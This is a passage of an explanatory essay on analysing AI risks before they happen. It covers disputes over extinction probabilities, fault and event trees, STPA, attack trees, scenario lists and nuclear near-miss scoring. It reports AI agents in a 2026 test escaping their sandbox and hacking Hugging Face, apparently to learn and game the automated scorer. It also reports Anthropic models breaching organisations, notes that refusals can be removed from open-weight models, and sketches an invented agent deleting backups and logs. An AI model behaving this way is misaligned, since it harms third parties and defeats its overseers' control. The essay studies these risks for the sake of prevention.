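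The Fukushima case supports all three premises of the argument against waiting, and shows that an unreliable estimate can justify cheap precautions even when it can't justify expensive ones. However, Hurricane Andrew and Fukushima are famous because the disasters happened. Warnings that came to nothing get less study, and false alarms also do harm.

### The case against AI extinction probabilities

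In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known objection to such numbers in AI. They argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a government must justify limiting people's freedom, especially when the burden is heavy and falls unevenly. If it forbids companies to release their models openly, for example, it must be able to explain the probability behind the ban. They identify three ways to support a probability and argue that none of them works for human extinction from AI.

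An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident rate of similar drivers. Those drivers are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to supply a rate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect and that extinction from AI differs from other forecasting problems only in degree, but they consider it further from past experience than even unusual political events.

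Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it does not address whether people would lose control of AI.

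The remaining option is to rely on forecasters' own guesses, which differ greatly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons were mostly speculation about what AI might do, without quantitative models.

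A forecaster might still earn trust with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record cannot reveal exaggerated estimates of rare events. Forecaster F always reports an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, which happens for roughly 1% of events. If G's lowest forecast is ε, F's average advantage per forecast is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck on the scores. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴, which is about 100 million for ε = 0.01. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion forecasts for the same ε.

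These enormous numbers depend on the set-up, in which F and G answer different questions and most questions are about events that are not rare. An analyst who looked only at the rare events could catch a large exaggeration much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record would already be evidence against her forecasts. But the 300 events could not be human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI, just as a good record on elections would not make someone a credible forecaster of alien landings.

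Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values a reason to report one near the top, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, but set those reasons aside because they believe the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

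When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added a preface narrowing their criticism. They write that quantitative forecasting is generally good, and Narayanan advises a panel that does it for AI. They object that extinction probabilities are "not the result of a validated model or method", although policymakers may treat them as if they were.

The objection therefore challenges the reliability of extinction estimates and their use to justify burdensome policy. It does not show that analysing harms in advance is useless, and both men contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser. The objection is weaker against an estimate for the invented break-in, because the developer can observe parts of that scenario even though the whole has never happened.

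### Attempts to build reference classes

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing reference classes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several kinds of event that might resemble the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and estimated how often some of them ended in extinction. Four of these estimates, all weighted averages, show how much the estimated rate depends on the kind of event chosen for comparison.

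| Comparison | What the figure measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new, far more intelligent species | Share of other species that it drives extinct | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

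The highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Different ways of combining and interpreting the comparisons put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the 3.9% figure for inventions depends heavily on the prior, as the developer's estimate did after three clean years.

Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and discusses the complaint that it leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite comparison. He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low number. For example, a person who gives a high probability of extinction is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, and critics can then ask whether AI would resemble humans in the relevant ways. Reference classes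 are therefore useful for finding the source of a disagreement. But a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to answer the criticism that the numbers are unreliable.

The shortage of suitable cases also undermines reassuring estimates. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that projecting from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that projection would describe current AI, and the people who are worried have future systems in mind.

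### The atmospheric ignition calculation

In 1942, scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project faced an unprecedented extinction risk. An atomic explosion might become hot enough to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and the first atomic test went ahead in 1945.

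Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses this work as a standard for warnings about AI. It responds to a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei warned that in as little as six months to a year, large numbers of AI agents acting together might seize control of much of the internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such possibilities deserve investigation, according to the article, but people substitute the severity of an outcome for its probability. It recommends that analysts examine capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

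The demand is reasonable, and meeting it requires analysing the harm before it happens, as the physicists did when they had no past cases of an atmosphere igniting to study. They could use a theory of how nuclear reactions release energy and how hot air loses it, but no equivalent theory exists for whether people will lose control of AI. The botnet warning is easier to examine because testers can measure whether agents break into computers, copy themselves and survive attempts to remove them.

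The article places a particular responsibility for supplying evidence on the technical experts who give warnings. In 1942, however, the calculation supported a decision to go ahead with a dangerous test, and the scientists needed evidence that the test was safe. If their example sets the standard for AI, that standard applies to developers who say a new system is safe as well as to critics who say it is not.

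### How reliable a number a policy needs

When the possible loss is enormous, a tiny probability can seem to justify almost anything. The mathematician Gowers (2026) gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, while explaining why he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but nobody has measured the 0.1%. If the true reduction were one in a billion, the expected number would be about eight. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position on the risk.

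Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. His reply is a reason to be less confident that restrictions would backfire, but it doesn't make the extinction estimates more reliable. The remaining disagreement is about whether the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict AI or on those who would build it.

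For a smaller harm, how reliable a probability estimate needs to be depends on the price of the precaution. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of the $1.1 billion break-in at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, so their expected losses are $11 million and $110,000 a year. The developer can choose among three measures that would each prevent the break-in completely, at $11,000, $1.1 million or $110 million a year (all these figures are invented). Judging by expected losses alone, both analysts would buy the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if the $11,000 measure were unavailable, because the first analyst would then buy the $1.1 million measure and the second would not.

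## Setting out how the harm could come about

Some people who distrust overall probabilities of AI catastrophe still want to know exactly how one would happen. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two longtime critics of predictions of environmental collapse, is just as sceptical of "p(doom)", the popular name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. But it calls on analysts to examine the pathways to a catastrophe. In the two writers' experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the precautions that would help are less sweeping than either side expects.

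Engineers and security specialists have several tools for describing such pathways. These tools differ mainly in where the analyst starts, which may be the harm itself, the first thing that goes wrong, a single component, the way people and machines control one another, or an attacker's goal.

### Backward from the harm

An analyst builds a **fault tree** by writing the harm at the top and asking what would have to happen to cause it. She then asks the same about each answer, until she reaches events simple enough to check. Each event is connected to its causes by a gate. An AND gate means all the causes must happen to produce the event above, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

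Suppose the harm in the invented case is that the company permanently loses its data. A small fault tree (also invented) might require all three of the following:

- The agent gets out of the test environment, because a network setting is wrong (A) or because one of its tools can reach the internet (B).
- The agent obtains a login that lets it delete the company's data (C).
- No usable backup survives, because the agent can reach the backups and deletes them (D) or because they never worked and nobody had checked (E).

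In short:

harm = (A or B) and C and (D or E)

The analyst then looks for **minimal cut sets**, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has four: ACD, ACE, BCD and BCE. Event C is in all of them, so ensuring that no single login could delete the data would close every route in the tree, while correcting the network setting would close only two. The analyst can therefore decide which fix to fund first without estimating any probabilities.

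Fault trees work best when the harm is specific and the analyst knows the system well, which makes them hard to apply to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can divide a modern AI model in this way, and that a model may fail in ways no analyst has included in the tree. They compare the task to analysing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. The tree above partly avoids the difficulty by treating the agent as a single unknown and analysing the networks, logins and backups around it.

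### Forward from the first thing to go wrong

In an **event tree**, the analyst works forward from an **initiating event**, the first departure from normal operation. The tree splits at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails, so one initiating event can have many endings.

For the company in the invented case, the initiating event is the agent's unauthorised entry into its systems. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

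| What happens after the entry | Probability | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's monitoring misses it | 0.3 | The developer stops the agent and warns the company |
| The company's defences fail | 0.2 | The company locks the agent out |
| The agent reaches a critical system | 0.1 | The agent damages only minor systems |
| Damage exceeds $1 billion | 0.05 | The company suffers a smaller loss |

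Only one of the tree's five endings is the billion-dollar loss. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has already happened. The 0.2 is therefore the rate at which the company's defences fail against an intruder that has already escaped the developer's monitoring, not against intruders in general. Such an intruder is probably better than average at hiding, so an analyst who took the figure from the company's routine security tests might well make it too low. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of the billion-dollar loss for each unauthorised entry, but this result is valid only if the analyst estimated each probability on that assumption.

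Drawing the tree also makes its simplifications easier to see. In this tree, a developer who notices the entry always stops the agent in time. A more careful analyst would add a branch in which the developer notices the entry but the agent deletes the data before anyone can act.

Event trees suit systems whose safeguards operate in a known order. Engineers often combine them with fault trees in a **bow-tie** diagram, which has a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the agent's entry is the critical event, a properly closed test environment belongs on the left because it prevents the entry, and offline backups belong on the right because they limit the damage.

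### When one part fails, and when none does

In **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system part by part and lists how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. For example, the developer's monitoring might fail because its alerts go to a former employee. The cause is that nobody updated the list of recipients, and the effect is that the agent runs unmonitored for a whole weekend. FMEA suits design reviews because it requires the analyst to examine every part, including routine ones. It is less good at finding accidents that happen only when several parts fail at once.

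An extended version ranks the failures. Analysts commonly score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A severe failure can then rank below a less severe one. In an invented example, a failure that destroys the backups scores 10, 2 and 9, for a product of 180, while one that delays a weekly report scores 4, 7 and 7, for a product of 196. Anyone using such scores for catastrophic risks should also look at severity on its own.

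People sometimes use the term "failure-mode analysis" more loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses it for an account of how AI might contribute to extinction or permanent collapse, and why safeguards and recovery attempts might not prevent it. The paper gives no scores and no probability of extinction, so it can suggest scenarios but not rank them.

Some accidents happen although every part works. **System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA) is designed to find them. Its developer, the engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that safety belongs to a whole system and that nobody can establish it by checking the parts one at a time. The analyst draws who or what controls each process and what information comes back, then looks for **unsafe control actions**. The command to stop the agent, for example, could be unsafe in four ways:

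- Nobody gives it while the agent is inside the company's systems.
- Somebody gives it when the agent is halfway through rewriting a database, which leaves the data unusable.
- Somebody gives it too late, after the agent has deleted the backups.
- It lasts only an hour, after which the agent restarts with the stolen login still in its memory.

None of these requires a component to malfunction. The monitoring software might raise the alarm at once, and the manager who must approve stopping the agent might reply within the 30 minutes that the developer's rules allow, but the agent could delete the data in ten minutes. Touzet and colleagues give a similar example from the release of an AI model, in which an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure while the human who could overrule it is delayed.

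STPA fits AI agents well because people, software and models all send one another instructions. It lists dangerous situations, but the analyst needs another method to estimate how likely they are.

### When someone is trying to cause the harm

An **attack tree** has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it below, with the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree. Unlike a flood, a blocked attacker will look for another way in, so closing the most popular route may reduce the risk very little. The agent in the invented case is like an attacker in this respect, because it can try a second route when the first one fails.

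In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving from one system to another. They considered attack trees but decided against them because a detailed tree describes one particular network, and they wanted to know how AI affects attacks on many different ones. Data about particular networks are also scarce, and experts would have had to estimate an unmanageable number of branches.

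They also added a third gate, CHOICE, for cases in which any of several methods would work but the attacker can attempt only one. Suppose two methods each succeed half the time, independently of each other. An attacker who can try both would succeed 75% of the time, but one who must choose would succeed only 50% of the time. Using an OR gate for the second attacker would therefore overestimate the danger.

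**STRIDE**, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is quicker to use. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, and the agent in the invented case could carry out all of them:

- **Spoofing:** it logs in as an employee.
- **Tampering:** it changes the company's data.
- **Repudiation:** it deletes the logs, so nobody can prove what it did.
- **Information disclosure:** it copies confidential records to an outside server.
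- **Denial of service:** it locks the staff out.
- **Elevation of privilege:** it turns an ordinary login into an administrator's.

An analyst can check each part of a system against the six STRIDE threat categories in an afternoon. This produces a list of separate threats, so she still needs a tree diagram to show how one leads to another.

More recent advice on AI, in Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, is to start with what needs protection, decide which actions a system must never take, and include accidents as well as attacks. It also warns against ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. The warning is useful, but the mistake in this example is leaving out exposure, here the number of interactions.

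### Choosing scenarios for AI

Nobody can draw a tree for everything an AI system might do, so researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, narrow the possibilities with a grid of attackers, targets and types of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with cyberattacks. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets come from official lists of critical sectors, such as finance and health care. Combining these with the types of attack gives 560 possible scenarios.

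In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues narrowed the possible attacks to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had often happened before and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios where they expected AI to provide noticeable **uplift**, the increase in an actor's chance of success from using AI. They also removed near-duplicates and revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. The final scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Two pairs differ mainly in the size of the victim, so the researchers can examine whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. They then estimated probabilities and losses for each scenario.

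A short list like this is practical, but favouring attacks with a long history makes the analysis rely on past cases, which prospective analysis is supposed to avoid. Murray and colleagues try to correct for this by including some novel elements. All nine scenarios also begin with a human attacker, so they would not include the invented break-in, which nobody intended. The researchers mean their method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

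Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system instead. Their framework, PRA for AI, adapts **probabilistic risk assessment** (PRA), the step-by-step method engineers used in the Reactor Safety Study. Assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For the agent in the invented case, the list would include its skill at exploiting software, its command line and its accidental network connection. The assessors then trace how each could lead to harm. Because they don't need to name an attacker first, they are more likely to find the break-in.

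Wisakanto and colleagues report likelihood in wide bands because they consider precise probabilities unsuitable for new or very rare events. Touzet and colleagues describe the framework as having nine levels of likelihood and six of severity, with severity running from "marginal" to "globally catastrophic". If each likelihood band covered a factor of ten, the event tree's 3 in 10,000 would fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Reporting a band is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can support, but the band's edges are arbitrary. For example, a risk of 9 in 10,000 would share a band with a risk of 2 in 10,000 but not with one of 11 in 10,000.

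The wider search also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the framework's own website, says that thorough assessments take a lot of time and expertise, and that ready-made categories may discourage assessors from considering unusual scenarios. An assessor with limited time could use SaferAI's grid for deliberate misuse and save the wider search for what an agent might do by itself.

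### A pre-mortem of a terrorist attack

In a **pre-mortem**, a team imagines that a disaster has already happened and works out how it came about. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one in 2026 on a hypothetical major terrorist attack enabled by AI. They identified weaknesses in current frontier models and worked through the most probable ways an attack could unfold. Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that they hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened anyway, to make the discussion afterwards better informed so that governments could prevent a second or third.

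They concluded that the attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which people can use only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor conversations and suspicious users. Casper thinks that these measures work very well together, though not perfectly, and that attackers would have to trick the model with carefully written requests.

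Open-weight models are much harder to protect, because a user can retrain a downloaded copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper puts the cost at a few thousand dollars at most. He also says that about 15,000 models with their refusals removed are already available on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading models, so many attackers would not need to do the retraining themselves.

Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about six months, so he expects that by around Christmas 2026 one might match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two powerful closed models. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less public research.

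A pre-mortem cannot show how likely an attack is, because the team starts by assuming that one has happened. Casper's dates depend mainly on what models will be able to do, but terrorists may be slow to use those capabilities. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, terrorist groups tend to prefer proven methods, because a new weapon that fails wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. This preference is a good reason to doubt that terrorists will rush to use biological weapons, but they can also use AI to become better with guns and bombs.

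### Scenarios that nobody listed

For Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, and found that the group had used leading AI systems to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. None of this has yet caused a catastrophe, but Breaking Defense (2026) describes how the gains could accumulate. Militants could learn from an AI system how to use a captured machine gun, win more battles with it, and capture more advanced weapons, which AI could also help them use. Casper says that AI companies and government institutes concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks, so an assessor who copied their lists could miss this scenario.

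No list of scenarios is complete, and adding detail can leave out even more possibilities. A security specialist who estimates how often an agent will obtain a login can allow for methods she could not name. If she instead estimates the chances of three particular methods, her estimate leaves out all the others. Murray and colleagues accept that breaking a step into specific pathways will "inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". They therefore don't break a step down when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

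Each type of threat needs more than one scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) found that scenarios vary about as much within a type of threat as between types, so a developer that has planned for one kind of cyberattack may be poorly prepared for another.

It helps to have two teams list scenarios without consulting each other. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. The teams named 25 between them, so they missed about five.

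The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because they will find the same obvious scenarios and miss the same obscure ones. One way to make them think differently is to ask one team to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues report that Leveson recommends this approach because people arguing that a system is safe tend to focus on evidence that supports their case.

Outsiders can also help if they can see what a developer considered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% for its published risk models and recommended that the developer also publish those it had not prioritised. Readers could then tell whether the developer had set a missing scenario aside or had never thought of it.

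Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing pathways in both directions, and each direction reveals different gaps. An analyst working forward from the agent's skill at writing emails may realise that the agent could simply ask an employee for a password. Working backward from a billion-dollar loss, she may notice that altered payment records could cost as much as deleted ones, and that automatic backups would copy the alterations.

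The assessment still needs an explicit allowance for scenarios that everyone missed, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is certainly too low. Wisakanto and colleagues call for an "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks. A developer could set its size by comparing an old list of scenarios with later events. If 10 of its last 40 security incidents did not match any scenario on the list (invented figures), the list covered 75% of them. Dividing the estimate of 3 in 10,000 by 0.75 would raise it to 4 in 10,000. Minor incidents may be a poor guide to disasters, so the right allowance could be far larger.

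Some precautions are useful even if the list is incomplete. An offline copy of the company's data, for example, would limit the damage from deletion even if the agent got in by a method nobody had imagined.

### Why a good story seems likely

Writing a scenario can also make it seem more likely to the people who write it. People tend to think an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert may overestimate a theoretical risk because it is widely discussed. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but can never make it more probable.

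"An agent breaks into a company" sounds more convincing when it continues "over a holiday weekend, using the forgotten account of a former contractor", because the added details explain how the break-in happened. But if a tenth of break-ins used such accounts, and a tenth of those took place on holiday weekends (invented figures), the longer version would describe only 1% of break-ins.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a harm because one route to it is improbable. In the event tree, four things have to go wrong in a row. That is a fair reason to give this route a low probability, but the company could also lose $1 billion by other routes, and the risk is the total for all of them. An assessor can check for both mistakes by asking experts how likely the broad harm is before they read any scenario, then comparing their answers with the total from the trees.

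## Learning from near misses

The event tree for the invented case gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss for each unauthorised entry. To turn this into a yearly risk, the developer needs to know how often its agents get into other companies' systems. It can count those entries long before one of them causes a disaster. If there are 20 a year (an invented figure, like all the numbers for this case), the expected rate of disasters is

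20 × 0.0003 = 0.006 a year

or about one every 170 years. Three years without a disaster could show only that the rate was probably below one a year.

An entry that does little damage is a **near miss**, an event that went part of the way to a severe harm before something stopped it. The developer can also use near misses to check the tree's probabilities. In the tree, monitoring misses 30% of entries, or about six of the 20. If it actually missed 14, the developer should raise that probability from 0.3 to about 0.7, which would more than double the estimated risk. The later branches are much harder to check because only six entries in 1,000 should reach a critical system. At 20 entries a year, the developer would wait about eight years to see one.

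### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored near misses at American reactors for decades. In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study recommended analysing "precursors" with the study's own methods. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC set up the **Accident Sequence Precursor programme** to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two kinds of event that can qualify:

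- **Something starts to go wrong.** A plant loses its outside power supply, for example. Analysts calculate the probability that an event like this would end in damage to the reactor core.
- **A safeguard is out of order, but nothing happens that requires it.** Analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. The precursor threshold is higher at some plants, because the event must also score above a standard type of shutdown in which the plant loses its usual cooling. A 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 in a million and did not count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million.

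Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and initial screening removed 141 of them, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts identified nine precursors among the remaining 24. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a failed generator, for which the operator had not filed a report.

To score an event, analysts start with a PRA model of the plant, which consists of fault trees and event trees. They change the model so that whatever failed in the real event is certain to fail. Safeguards that worked keep their usual probability of failure, because they might not work next time.

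### The storm at Duane Arnold

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running. The core was undamaged, and inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

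The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) nevertheless gave the event a score of 8 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,250. The main steps were:

1. Set the probability of losing outside power to 1, and of every other initiating event to 0.
2. Mark the strainer as clogged, and a fire pump as out of service for maintenance.
3. Assume that nobody could restore outside power in the first 12 hours.
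4. Leave the generators and the main emergency cooling systems at their usual probabilities of failure.
5. Add up the probabilities of all the routes to core damage.

About 35% of the total came from one sequence of events, in which both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

The analysts' 90% range ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, a factor of 20. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from some of their modelling choices. For example, they counted portable backup equipment, such as spare generators and pumps, as protection for the plant, although they had little data on its reliability. Without that equipment in the model, the score would have been about ten times higher.

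The scores are more useful for comparing events than as exact probabilities. Duane Arnold was the first event since 2012 to score above 1 in 10,000, according to the NRC's report for 2020. It was one of two such events among the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and those two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Counting near misses would therefore have been a poor measure of the danger.

### Scoring the invented break-in

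The same rule works on the invented event tree. Each safeguard that failed counts as 1, and the others keep their original probabilities.

| How far the agent got | Calculation | Score | Expected number in 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's monitoring stopped it | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0003 | 700 |
| It passed monitoring, but the company's defences stopped it | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.001 | 240 |
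| It passed both but damaged only minor systems | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 | 54 |
| It reached a critical system but caused a smaller loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | About 6 |

All four would be precursors under the NRC's general thresholds, and the last three would be significant precursors. A developer with time to investigate only a few should start at the bottom of the table.

The developer should not add up the scores to estimate how many disasters to expect. Weighting each score by the number of events expected to receive it gives a total of about 1 disaster per 1,000 entries, but the tree predicts only 0.3. The total is too high because the scores treat safeguards that failed as certain to fail, but don't treat those that worked as certain to work. To estimate the yearly rate, the developer should multiply the number of entries per year by 0.0003, as before.

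### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for downloading AI models. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' hacking skills, so it ran them with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

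| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal system |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet; a team at OpenAI notices unauthorised messages and internet access |
| July 5 | After an outage, security staff begin to investigate and later rebuild the shared system, without understanding what the agents have been doing |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
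| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, which traces the attack to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face seems to have stopped the intrusion itself, cutting off the agents' access on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's alert came six days later, and by then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

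Hugging Face's defences therefore worked, but only after the agents had been inside for about two days. The invented tree leaves out this kind of late response.

The agents' motive is disputed. OpenAI says a primary driver was trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI asked to investigate, told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI also describes this interest in the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that can already produce them.

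METR found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, rather than the one or two previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Axios reported that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, but the company did not disclose this until July 30, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

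### Near misses that nobody knows about yet

A search of public sources on July 15, 2026 would have found neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the breaches at the three organisations, although all had already happened. A search on July 18 would have found the attack but not its cause. OpenAI had better access to the evidence than any outsider but was still asking whether it was a victim. The earliest warning sign, the message of May 12, came almost 70 days before OpenAI realised what its agents had done.

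Even after an incident, counts can leave out near misses. The AI Incident Database records the case as one entry with a single date, July 11, but OpenAI's timeline includes several earlier occasions when agents got past a restriction.

Such delays also happen outside AI. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a thin steel lining held back the coolant. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years, according to the NRC's *Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005). Together with two other faults at the plant, it scored 6 in 1,000. Each year that the leak went unnoticed, the plant's record looked better even though the lid was getting weaker.

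An analyst can partly correct for delays in discovery by leaving the most recent agent runs out of the calculation. Suppose break-ins take three months to come to light, and agent use grows steadily at the eightfold yearly rate assumed earlier for the invented developer. About 40% of all agent runs so far would have taken place in the last three months. Break-ins during those runs would not have been discovered yet, so a clean record is not evidence that those runs were free of them. Excluding those runs raises the ceiling from the rule of three by nearly 70%. This correction doesn't account for break-ins that never come to light.

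### Whether small accidents predict large ones

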